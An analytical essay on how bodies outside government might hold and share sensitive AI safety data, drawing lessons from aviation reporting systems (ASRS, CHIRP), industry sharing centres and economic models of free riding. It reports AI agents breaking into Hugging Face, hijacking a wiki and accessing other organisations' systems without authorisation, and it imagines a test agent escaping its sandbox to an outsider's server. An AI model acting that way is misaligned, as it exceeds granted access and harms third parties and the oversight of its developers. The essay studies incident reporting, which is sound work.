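# Non-State Custodians and Information-Sharing Bodies for Sensitive AI Safety Data

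## What a non-state custodian is and what it would hold

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, learn things about those models that nobody else is in a position to know. Their tests show which models could help someone mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, which safeguards users have learned to defeat, and when a system has done something its operators never intended. Other developers could use that knowledge to avoid the same failures, and governments could use it to prepare. But some of it is too dangerous to publish, and companies and their employees often have reasons not to give it to a state.

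A non-state custodian would be a body outside government that stores sensitive safety information it receives from others and decides under set rules who may learn what. Older industries offer partial models. Pilots send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs separately from the aviation regulator, and firms in many sectors share security warnings through member-run Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs).

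*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes an early design for sharing AI safety information. The public record was thin at the time. The AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports, but they covered only tangible harms from systems already in use. Under the proposal, developers would send details of training and architecture only to governments, and information about risks, harms and safeguards to governments, other developers and independent experts. Developers would receive information only if they contributed their own. Damaging reports could reach competitors without the developer's name on them, and developers might pay a deposit, returned if they took part in good faith. The paper does not assign these tasks to a separate body, but someone has to remove the names, check who has contributed and hold the deposits, and a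 developer is unlikely to trust a competitor to do so.

### Four functions

A custodian takes information in, keeps it, analyzes it and releases it.

Intake rules determine who may submit information, what it may cover, and whether submission is mandatory. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the developers' industry body, distinguishes sharing, reporting, and response, which people often conflate. Sharing is continuous and flows in several directions. Reporting is formally notifying an authority after an event that meets set criteria, and response is containing that event while it unfolds. A custodian is mainly involved in sharing, although it may pass on material for reporting and response. The Forum warns that if joining a sharing scheme exposes contributors to reporting duties, they "will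 rationally limit what they share".

Storing this data creates a security risk, because a body that holds records of unfixed flaws from six companies is a more attractive target for attackers than any one of them. It also creates a legal risk, because courts and prosecutors can demand the records a private body holds.

To be useful, a custodian has to analyze the reports it holds as well as store them. An odd event at one company may look like a bug, but the same event at three companies in a month is a finding, and only someone who sees all three reports can make it. The custodian therefore needs staff who understand the systems, and the developers want to hire the same people.

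Release is the hardest of the four to design. Kolt and colleagues suggest that an incident report could describe the hazardous use and leave out the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. They concede that a report with names removed may still identify the developer, for instance through the tests it describes. A custodian can also limit what recipients do with the material. Under the Forum's agreement, members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes.

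### Kinds of custodian

The member-run exchange is the kind of custodian that already operates for frontier AI. Six companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) share information through the Frontier Model Forum under a voluntary agreement of March 2025. A draft scheme called SAFE, which Cybersecurity Dive describes, would add deadlines for telling customers and the exchange about an incident. Members have a reason to contribute because they get something in return, and they also write the exchange's rules.

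An independent charity has no members to please. It can take disclosures from employees, which an exchange run by their employers is poorly placed to do. But it has no right to company data and nothing obvious to offer companies in return for it.

A standards body writes rules for an industry and may collect information to check compliance. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the three companies planned to launch one, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight by early 2027. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of that report, the planned work includes a system for accrediting auditors and norms for how developers report safety and security incidents.

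Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit research groups METR and Redwood Research, become custodians largely as a side effect of their work. When a developer invites them to examine a model or an incident, they end up holding records that nobody else outside the company has seen.

An international organization would answer to several states rather than to one. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI favors a US-led forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, like the one that polices American stockbrokers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency with the power to block a release, which would be a regulator and therefore not a custodian in the sense above.

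### The data

Broadly, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a boundary it was meant to respect. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. An agent that enters a forbidden system but does no damage fits both definitions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as a type of incident, but notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025.

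A custodian might hold five kinds of material, including information about near misses. Each kind can harm some people if it leaks and others if it is kept secret.

| Material | Who is harmed if it leaks | Who is harmed if nobody learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | The reporting company, through lawsuits and bad press; outsiders, if the report describes an escape route that others can copy | Developers running the same kind of test, and the owner of the next system an agent reaches |
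| Model vulnerabilities, such as a jailbreak (an input that defeats a model's safeguards) | Anyone exposed to misuse before developers fix the flaw | Users and victims of other models with the same flaw |
| Results on dangerous capabilities | The public, if the results point an attacker to a workable method; the company, if rivals learn its methods | Governments, hospitals and utilities that could have prepared |
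| Threat intelligence (who is attacking models, and how) | Companies under attack, because attackers change their methods; people whom a report wrongly accuses | The attacker's next target |
| Disclosures by employees | The employee, who may lose a job or face a lawsuit; colleagues whom the disclosure misjudges | The public, and sometimes the company's own board |

The risks also last for different lengths of time. A vulnerability is much less dangerous once developers have fixed it, so a custodian can hold it briefly and then publish it. A result showing that a model can help design a pathogen may stay dangerous for years. An employee's name never becomes safe to release without that person's consent.

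The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". It has no separate category for near misses, even though the Forum argues that voluntary channels suit them better than mandatory reports do. It also omits disclosures by employees, which is unsurprising because the agreement is among employers.

### Who told whom about the Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, shows how this information travels without a custodian. On July 16, the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its infrastructure and mentioned a report to law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know who was behind the attack or which model had powered it, and OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible.

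OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. That date comes from OpenAI's later report, quoted in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*; Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* gives July 16. On July 19, an internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials found in OpenAI's investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and according to Willison, OpenAI then realized that the two companies were investigating the same event. OpenAI said so publicly on July 21.

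Others learned of the breach at different times. OpenAI privately told the maker of a software product about a flaw that OpenAI's models had exploited, and named the product publicly only a week later (OpenAI, 2026). By July 28 it was notifying the owners of other services whose accounts the agents had used. President Trump's technology adviser received a briefing, according to a news report reproduced by Representative Ted Lieu's office. OpenAI also notified authorities in the European Union, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. California had a law on reporting such events, but a state official told a hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. OpenAI published its full report on August 26, the same day that METR and Redwood Research published a separate one.

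A custodian would have made only a limited difference during those days in July. OpenAI could not have reported the attack to it, because OpenAI had not noticed the attack. Hugging Face could have sent the custodian the traces of the attack, and the custodian could then have asked every frontier developer to search its logs, which might have saved a few days.

The better opportunity came earlier. According to Mission Local, OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May and conceded in its report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Those signals could have been the basis for near-miss reports. After OpenAI's disclosure, the public also learned that agents at Anthropic and Meta had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. A shared warning in May or June would have given those companies reason to check, though nobody can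 say whether they would have found anything.

### The public, the government or a custodian

A developer with something to disclose can publish it, report it to a government or give it to a custodian.

What happened to OpenAI after July 21 is the best available evidence that fear of penalties is rational. In early August the attorneys general of 15 states told the company to preserve eleven categories of records, including all internal "concerns, complaints, or recommendations" about additional safeguards for testing, and demanded that it stop running evaluations of that type (Office of the Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Alabama followed with a subpoena, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reported a further inquiry by 42 attorneys general and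 questions from members of both houses of Congress. A lawyer at a rival company could reasonably conclude that a candid memo about a near miss is a liability.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) make the general point in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that while reporting is voluntary, companies that volunteer information draw more scrutiny than those that do not. However, the officials were reacting to a break-in with a real victim, so their conduct is weaker evidence of how they would treat an event that hurt no one.

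Publishing sensitive safety data can be dangerous, as OpenAI's delay in naming the flawed software suggests. Some people also worry about giving all of it to a government, because a state that knows which models can break into computer networks may want to use them and may not tell its citizens what it knows. In August 2026 the White House briefed companies on a framework for voluntarily submitting models to a government review of their cyber capabilities lasting up to 30 days. The Center for AI Safety reported that officials did not plan to release the framework's details.

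One argument against a custodian is that governments can keep companies' secrets too. California already has a confidential channel for incident reports and for summaries of risk from models in internal use (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). CalMatters (2025) noted that the public cannot obtain the incident reports through records requests, but the legislature and governor can see them, perhaps with redactions. GovAI recommends a legal requirement to report near misses and trials of safe harbors, which reduce penalties for companies that report promptly and candidly. If such rules worked, they would remove much of the fear that makes a custodian attractive.

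A private body, such as a charity or industry forum, also has no power to order a company to stop a test or hand over a log. Kolt and colleagues want government recipients to have the legal authority to act on what they learn. METR and Redwood Research obtained about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity, and METR called the access an excellent precedent, but they worked within limits that OpenAI had set. According to Mission Local, they agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been or how well it had investigated. OpenAI also chose the period they could study, which was 18 days according to Mission Local but one week according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) that cites *The New York Times*.

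Keeping reports confidential would also limit public argument. Arnold and Llerena observe that many of the sharpest questions about the breach came from academics, rival companies' staff and online skeptics, none of whom would have seen a confidential file. In another case, OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reported that outside researchers discovered this, not OpenAI or the European regulator. A custodian could make matters worse by letting a company say that it had told someone. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how the Frontier Model Forum's agreement worked in practice. 李 reports that one person who had worked with the Forum said, of the planned standards authority, that companies and policymakers sometimes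 create a new body in response to public worry.

These objections are close to decisive where an AI system has harmed someone, because victims need to know about it and a private body should not be able to keep it from them. The objections are weaker for near misses, which would usually go unreported if reports were not confidential.

### A hypothetical near miss

Suppose Company A, a frontier developer, is testing an agent internally. The agent gets out of the test environment and reaches an outsider's server. Company A's engineers notice and stop it within hours. They find no sign of damage, the server's owner has seen nothing unusual, and nobody outside the company knows.

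California law may well not require Company A to report. Arnold and Llerena note that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, and the fourth requires both deception by the model and evidence of a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Publishing would invite letters like those OpenAI received, and might show other people how to repeat the escape. Staying silent has no immediate downside for the company, but it leaves the server's owner unable to check the machine and gives no warning to Company B, which is about to run a similar test. One of the engineers who stopped the agent thinks the owner and Company B should both know.

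## How aviation's confidential reporting works and what carries over to AI

Company B is in much the same position as Trans World Airlines (TWA) was in the autumn of 1974. That October, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport near Washington misunderstood an air traffic control clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The pilots told United, which warned its other pilots but had no way to warn those at other airlines. On December 1, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake in the same place and hit the mountain. All 92 people on board died. According to NASA's *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, the missed warning led to the idea of a national reporting system.

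### Why the reports went to NASA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, started its own reporting program in the spring of 1975 and offered a limited waiver of discipline to people who reported promptly. Reynard, writing as director of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), recalls in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that people in aviation had misgivings about giving sensitive reports to the agency that could punish them. The FAA therefore asked NASA, a research agency with no power over pilots, to receive the reports, remove identifying details and analyze the rest. ASRS opened on April 15, 1976, and the FAA still funds it.

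NASA is also a state body, so ASRS separates reporters from the enforcer but not from the state. ASRS staff pass reports of crimes to the Justice Department and analyze data for Congress and federal agencies on request. The arrangement doesn't help someone who objects to any part of government having the information.

NASA has also tried to keep the industry at a distance. Contractors do most of the daily work, and NASA bars analysts, researchers and managers from having ongoing jobs with the FAA or airlines. It can do so because aviation has plenty of retired pilots, controllers and mechanics to hire. An AI reporting body may find such a rule harder to adopt, because frontier AI has hardly any retired engineers.

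### CHIRP, the British charity

In Britain, a charity does similar work. The Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP) began in 1982 and became a charity in 1996, according to a leaflet from the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which regulates British aviation. The CAA provides all the funding for CHIRP's aviation work and nominates one of its trustees, but it has no access to the database, according to CHIRP's *Annual Report 2024/25* (2025). CHIRP is therefore legally independent, unlike ASRS, but it also depends on the regulator for money.

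CHIRP is much smaller. It accepted 489 aviation reports in the year to March 2024, with the equivalent of 2.2 full-time aviation staff, according to CHIRP's *Aviation Programme Report for FY2023-24* (2024). But it does more with each report. If the reporter agrees, CHIRP takes the concern to the employer or the regulator. In one case, ground staff had tried to declare boarding complete while cabin crew were still managing a queue of passengers at the aircraft door. The company changed its boarding policy after CHIRP raised the matter.

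CHIRP also gives the CAA assessments of particular companies, based on reports about them and the companies' responses. It supplied 17 in 2023-24. The assessments protect the employee who complained but not the employer, whereas ASRS analysts also delete company names. An AI custodian that worked like CHIRP could be useful to employees, but a developer would have little reason to send it anything voluntarily.

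### What happens to a report

Suppose a first officer misreads a clearance and flies through the wrong altitude. She fills in an ASRS form online or on paper. The identification strip at the top holds her name, her telephone numbers, and the type and date of the event. Below it, she describes the aircraft, weather and airspace, then recounts what happened in her own words.

Two analysts screen the report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They look for any danger that others need to know about at once, and they match the report with others on the same event, since the captain and the controller may also have filed. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. It leaves the reporter's name on both kinds of report.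 The form has a printed instruction not to use it to report accidents or crimes.

An analyst may telephone the first officer to clear up a point, so the report cannot be anonymous from the start. NASA then stamps the strip and returns it to her as proof that she filed, without keeping a copy. Analysts delete the names of people and companies and make the date and time less exact. They do this by hand because the details that could identify someone depend on the context. Finally, they code the report, check it, enter it in a public database and destroy the original. In 2018, the online database held only about 7 percent of the reports received, according to AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners.

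Destroying the original is a strong protection, because NASA cannot surrender a name it no longer has. American medical safety reports rely partly on a legal privilege instead. Destroying the original also means that nobody can go back to the reporter when a second event makes the first look more serious. An AI custodian would lose more by doing the same, because the logs that identify a developer may also be the evidence engineers need.

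ASRS analysts also do not investigate. Their mandate forbids them to contact other people to confirm or refute a report. When a report suggests a hazard, they alert whoever can fix it, such as an airport or an FAA office, but they cannot order a repair. They also publish excerpts in *CALLBACK*, a monthly bulletin. According to Reynard, NASA used to return the strip with a letter of thanks, two blank forms and the latest issue, because it expected people to stop reporting if they never saw a result.

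### The penalty waiver

The FAA offers reporters two protections. The first covers the report: since 1979 a regulation has barred the FAA from using ASRS reports, or information derived from them, in enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. The second covers the reporter. If the FAA learns of the first officer's mistake in some other way, perhaps from a controller, it may still find that she broke a rule. But it will not fine her or suspend her certificate if she meets four conditions, which the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out:

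1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident or an FAA action revealing a lack of qualification or competence.
3. The FAA has not found her, in an enforcement action, to have broken aviation law or regulations in the five years before the event.
4. She can prove that she sent or delivered a written report to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

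The FAA narrowed the original waiver of penalties in July 1979, after a dispute over whether reporters needed one at all. Reynard believed that keeping the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the program. He also thought that a reporting system could conceivably succeed without waiving penalties, but not without a ban on using reports against the people who made them. If he was right, an AI scheme should secure the ban first and treat the waiver as an extra.

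### The record after fifty years

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has taken in over 2.3 million in total, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In 2021 the FAA stated that no breach of confidentiality had occurred under NASA's management. The FAA is one of the agencies behind the program, but pilots' unions would have had strong reason to publicize a breach.

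Some of the safety changes are easy to trace to specific alerts. After an alert in 2023, Los Angeles International Airport committed to enlarging a painted "X" that pilots could miss in bad weather and moving it closer to the runway. After another alert, the FAA found that pilots' and controllers' charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern, and arranged a correction. The first quarterly report, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, records that staff issued 130 alert bulletins in the system's first quarter and received responses about 108 of them.

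NASA also credits ASRS with a part in the origins of collision-avoidance equipment and with considerable input into the 1981 sterile cockpit rule, which bars crews from unnecessary conversation and tasks during critical parts of a flight. The size of ASRS's contribution to each is harder to establish. Reynard conceded that it is "impossible to document a non-event" such as a prevented crash.

### What voluntary reports cannot show

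The number of reports depends on how many mistakes happen and what share of them people report, but the system's staff see only the number of reports. Forty reports in a year could come from 50 mistakes if people report 80% of them, or from 4,000 if they report 1%. If the number of reports doubles, flying may have become more dangerous, or pilots may have become more willing to report. Even a reliable count of mistakes would not give a rate without a denominator, such as the number of flights.

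Annual report totals can change for reasons other than safety. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, so the drop does not show that each flight became safer. Air traffic controllers' share of reports rose from about 1 percent to about 10 percent in 2010 and 2011, when controllers were getting a new reporting program of their own, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. When the total rose in 2023, NASA called it a sign of a "healthy safety culture" (AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*). It may have been, but the count alone cannot show that. CHIRP was more cautious when its flight crew reports fell from 98 to 52 in a year, saying it would investigate whether to be "concerned or reassured".

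People also choose whether to report, so some groups report more than others. CHIRP has noticed that airline staff tend to hold back during pay negotiations, and that ground handlers, who often change jobs, rarely report. Cabin crew send most of its reports, partly because many want to know whether their rosters are legal. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, found similar weaknesses in health care, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. It recommends combining voluntary reports with mandatory ones and with reports from the public.

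An AI custodian could reduce the first problem by asking developers how many hours of agent testing they had run, which would at least let it calculate reports per hour of testing. The second problem would remain, because the most careless developer might also report the least.

Hooey (2021), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*, recalls the argument of ASRS co-founder Charles Billings that the system's value lies in careful study of the stories. Counting incidents was always secondary. Careful study of individual accounts also suits AI well. A custodian that received thirty good accounts of escaped agents in a year could learn a great deal from them, even if it could not tell how often agents escape.

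### Six developers instead of thousands of pilots

Designers of AI schemes have already borrowed from aviation. The draft scheme SAFE cites the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as its model. But de-identification works far less well in a small group.

Suppose six developers belong to a scheme, and one of them reports that an agent escaped from a test. If the custodian removes the company's name, an outsider who knows nothing else has a one-in-six chance of guessing the source. If the report also mentions an unusual way of connecting the agent to other software, and only two of the six work that way, the outsider's chance rises to one in two. The other company that fits the description can identify the source, because it knows it did not send the report itself.

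The same kind of clue would do little to identify a pilot. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent ASRS 4,695 reports in February 2026. If each report came from a different pilot, a detail that ruled out two thirds of them would still leave 1,565 pilots.

Even in aviation, CHIRP could not disguise some reports in 2023-24 well enough to publish them, so it raised the general issues in its newsletters' editorials instead. An AI custodian might have to do that with much of what it received, and Company B would learn little from a notice that an unnamed developer's agent had escaped, with no explanation of how. The custodian could instead tell all six developers to check a particular connection, without describing the incident. It could also wait and release several cases together. Both would make it harder to guess which developer was involved, but the first removes the context that helps engineers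 find related flaws, and the second delays the warning.

De-identification would protect the engineer at Company A even less. Only a handful of people know about the escape, and her managers would recognize it in any useful description. A pilot's colleagues might recognize her report too, but the FAA has promised not to use it against her. That promise does not bind employers, and an AI engineer has most reason to fear her employer.

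### A waiver for a company

The ASRS waiver protects individuals who made a mistake, but most AI incident reports would come from companies, and the waiver's four conditions are poorly suited to them.

Inadvertence is fairly easy to judge when a pilot misreads an altitude, but an agent's escape may be unintended and still result from deliberate choices, such as running a test with weak network controls because stronger ones would have taken another month. A five-year clean record is reasonable to ask of a pilot, but a company that runs thousands of tests could lose its eligibility early and then have no reason to report. The 10-day limit would also be awkward, because a regulator could argue that in the Hugging Face case the 10 days had started with the early signals in May. The waiver probably wouldn't cover the breach itself, because it was an accident with a victim. Company A's near miss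 would be a better candidate if entering the outsider's server did not count as a crime.

It is also unclear who would grant the waiver for AI. The FAA can waive fines and suspensions because it imposes them. No single agency could have promised OpenAI that every state attorney general and member of Congress would take no action.

Aviation does have closer parallels for companies. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016) covers manufacturers and other approval holders that choose to disclose apparent failures to comply with FAA rules. Many airlines also run internal programs under agreements with the pilots' union and the FAA, which gives limited immunity to pilots who report through them. Most of these programs support sharing data with ASRS. NASA warns that a company running its own program may be tempted to suppress information that makes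 it look bad, which is one reason to have an outside system too. Frontier developers could adopt this arrangement, with protected reporting inside each company and copies of reports sent to a common custodian, although few AI engineers have a union to sign such an agreement.

### What the regulator can see without a report

An aviation regulator does not depend on voluntary reports to learn that something happened. Controllers watch aircraft on radar, and British law requires people in the industry to report accidents and certain other events to the authorities, even if they also report to CHIRP (the CAA's *What is the Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme* mentions this duty). Voluntary reports mainly help to explain why something happened.

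An organization can hold safety data and still fail to act on it. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 on which helicopters and commercial aircraft had come close to each other near the airport. Its chair said the figures came from a voluntary safety reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time", FlightGlobal reported. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash* reports that NTSB staff found the FAA had largely reviewed such events one at a time for rule violations and had missed the pattern. The NTSB included the failure to review available data in its finding of probable cause. A custodian of AI safety data would need people whose job is to look for patterns across reports,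 and a recipient willing to act on what they find.

An AI reporting system would also start with much less data. When a frontier developer tests an agent on its own machines, nobody is watching as an air traffic controller would, and outsiders may learn of an escape only if the agent reaches one of them and leaves a trace that they recognize. This makes a waiver of penalties less attractive. A pilot who files within 10 days gets protection in case the FAA finds out some other way. Company A believes that nobody outside has noticed its agent, so the same protection is worth little to it. A waiver would probably bring in few corporate near misses unless developers also faced a real chance of discovery, whether through outside evaluators, mandatory reporting or their own employees.

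## How industry sharing centers work and why members hold back

Companies have also shared sensitive warnings with one another for more than 25 years, without being offered a waiver of penalties. Members of an industry's sharing center, or ISAC, report attacks and receive other members' reports in return. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement among six AI companies is based on a similar principle, so the older centers' record is a fair guide to how well it might work.

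### A presidential directive and a private design

The idea came from the US government. The White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), which President Clinton signed that May, dealt with attacks on banks, power grids, telephone networks and other infrastructure. It told officials to encourage the infrastructure's owners to create a center that would collect and analyze information about vulnerabilities and intrusions, remove sensitive details and share the rest. Companies would decide how the center worked and how it dealt with a new warning center at the FBI. The directive suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a model and envisaged a center with "non-regulatory and non-law enforcement missions".

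The directive described a single center, but industries set up their own. In January 2001, 19 information technology companies announced the fourth of these centers, according to Nextgov's *IT firms unite to share security info* (2001). Clinton had also ordered studies of liability and of legal obstacles to sharing, so officials seem to have expected companies to hesitate from the start.

### How a warning reaches other banks

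The financial sector's center, FS-ISAC, is a nonprofit whose members are regulated financial firms and their trade associations. Its *Operating Rules* bar regulators from its channels, except for specifically authorized staff who need the information, for instance to protect their own systems. Central banks and regulators have a separate forum. Like NASA's aviation system, FS-ISAC keeps reports away from officials who could punish those who file them.

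Suppose a bank discovers an intruder in its mail server. It can report this through FS-ISAC's alert application, a chat platform or an email list, or directly to the center's analysts. Software confirms who sent the report and extracts the indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as the internet address the intruder used. FS-ISAC checks these against earlier reports and commercial databases, and an analyst assesses the submission. The center then alerts the relevant groups of members. Some members also have the indicators fed automatically into their security software.

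When a bank sends a report to FS-ISAC, the alert to other members does not name the bank unless it explicitly agrees, so FS-ISAC can know who sent the report while the other members do not. A forum can go further by allowing anonymous submissions, as FS-ISAC's *CERES Operating Rules* do for central banks and regulators, so that a submission poses "no competitive threat".

FS-ISAC shares a member's information with governments only with that member's explicit permission. Information moves more easily from governments to members. FS-ISAC has liaison staff at the American and British cybersecurity agencies who help bring government warnings to the banks.

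The rules also forbid members to discuss prices, sales or business plans, because a meeting of competitors can turn into a cartel. *Operating Rules v6.0* (2026), from the Australian center CI-ISAC, goes further and bars members from using anything they learn from one another for competitive advantage. That rule would be hard to enforce, because a company that knows about a rival's weakness cannot forget it when the two bid for the same customer.

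### The Traffic Light Protocol

The source of a report also decides how widely it may be shared by marking it with a color under the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP). FS-ISAC's version has four colors.

| Marking | Who else a recipient may tell |
|---|---|
| RED | Nobody outside the audience that the source named |
| AMBER | Colleagues who need to know, and service providers with a contractual duty of confidentiality |
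| GREEN | Peers, trusted government bodies and infrastructure partners, but not the public |
| WHITE | Anyone, subject to copyright |

If the source doesn't choose a color, FS-ISAC treats the report as AMBER. Centers use different versions of the markings. RH-ISAC, the retail industry's center, has five, and its *Data Handling Policy* tells recipients to get the source's explicit permission before sharing more widely than the marking allows.

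Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) colors work because members agree to respect them when they join, and at FS-ISAC former members must still respect them after they leave. The markings do not encrypt a message or physically stop a recipient from forwarding it. FIRST, an association of security response teams, states in the first version of its standard, *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, that TLP is not a classification scheme.

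In Company A's near miss, a test agent reached an outsider's server. If Company A marked its report AMBER under the protocol, engineers at Company B could fix their own test setup, but they could not warn the server's owner or tell a government. GREEN would let them tell a trusted government body, and a cautious lawyer at Company A would avoid it for that reason. Control over onward sharing makes companies more willing to report, but it can leave the person at risk uninformed.

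### Why refusing to share can pay

A member of an exchange receives the other members' reports even if it shares none of its own, so it may be tempted to receive reports without sending any, which economists call free riding.

A simple model shows when members will withhold reports. An exchange has n members. In each round, a member that shares a report loses c, and the report is worth b to each of the others. If everyone shares, each member gains (n − 1)b − c per round. A member that refuses avoids the loss of c. If there were only one round, every member would refuse, even when (n − 1)b is greater than c and they would all be better off if everyone shared.

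Repetition can change this. Suppose that one refusal ends all sharing for good, and that members value a benefit in the next round at δ times the same benefit now, where δ is between 0 and 1. A member that refuses gets (n − 1)b once and nothing afterwards. A member that keeps sharing gets a stream of payments worth ((n − 1)b − c)/(1 − δ) today. Sharing is at least as good as refusing when

((n − 1)b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ (n − 1)b,

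which simplifies to

**δ ≥ c/((n − 1)b).**

With six members, b = 1 and c = 3, each member receives 5 per round and gives up 3. The formula gives δ ≥ 3/5, so members share only if they value the next round at least 60% as much as the present one. This condition may be hard to meet in frontier AI. A developer that expects the next two years to decide which company leads may care little about the reports it would receive in year five.

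The cost c includes much more than the time it takes to write a report. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* lists legal risk, help to competitors, and the fear that news of an attack will hurt sales or the stock price. Help to competitors matters especially, because it grows with the number of members. If a report costs its sender an extra r in lost business for each rival it helps, the condition becomes

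δ ≥ c/((n − 1)b) + r/b.

In the example, r = 0.3 raises the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9. At r = 0.4 the threshold reaches 1, and no member shares, however patient. Recruiting more members lowers the first term but doesn't change the second.

The model also assumes that everyone notices a refusal. That is doubtful when alerts carry no names, since members cannot tell who has stopped sharing. Even if they could, that member might have had nothing to report. If the others notice a refusal only a quarter of the time, the threshold in the original example rises from 0.6 to about 0.86. So although anonymity reduces the downsides of sharing, it also protects free riders.

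A custodian can reduce this problem because it knows who has contributed and could publish a score for each member without revealing what anyone sent. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) shows that sufficiently patient firms can sustain sharing using an imperfect public rating system, or even their own imperfect observations of each other. FS-ISAC already offers a mild reward of this kind by considering how actively people share when it picks the committees that set its threat levels.

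The custodian could also expel a member that refuses to share. This deters refusal as strongly as ending all sharing, and it lets the other members keep sharing. Kolt and colleagues' proposal to give information only to developers that contribute works in much the same way. But in a group of six, expulsion would leave one frontier developer without safety warnings, which could harm the public.

### What economists predict about rivals

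*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each choose how much to spend on security and what fraction of the results to share. It finds that free riding can destroy the exchange of information even when sharing is free and neither firm cares whether the other is attacked.

In the simplest version, results that a partner shares protect a firm as well as its own spending does. Suppose two firms would each spend 10 on security if they worked alone. If both share half of what they learn, each can spend about 6.7, get the equivalent of another 3.3 from its partner, and be as secure as before. If the first firm then stops sharing, the second has to spend 10 again. Half of that spending still benefits the first firm, which now needs to spend only 5. The second firm gets nothing in return, so it has no reason to keep sharing. If it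 stops too, both go back to spending 10.

Gordon and colleagues show that sharing lowers firms' combined costs, but that when each firm chooses freely, the only stable outcome is that none of them share. They also show that sharing can leave a firm less secure, if it cuts its own security spending by more than its partner's information makes up for. Similarly, an AI developer that reads its rivals' test results might run fewer tests itself. One remedy they analyze charges each member for the other members' losses, minus a fixed subsidy. The sharing center would need to know what a breach would cost each member and how much spending reduces the risk, which nobody could estimate with much confidence for frontier AI.

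Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reach a more hopeful result by accounting for how customers respond. In their model, customers trust a firm more when they know its competitor shares security information with it, which raises demand and lets both firms charge more. The benefit is greatest when the firms' products are close substitutes, because those firms otherwise face the most pressure to cut prices. Closer competition can therefore lead to more sharing, although customers pay for part of the gain through higher prices.

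Firms in the model never share everything, because they also face "leakage costs", the business they lose if their reports get out. If one firm's sharing reduces demand for the other's product, neither shares anything.

Frontier developers sell fairly close substitutes, so the model suggests that they would share a good deal as long as customers found the sharing reassuring. Customers seem likely to be reassured when developers cooperate against criminals, but much less likely when a developer describes how its own agent escaped, since a leak could make them wary of every developer's agents.

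### How much members share in practice

Early evidence fit the pessimistic view. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said their company notified an ISAC.

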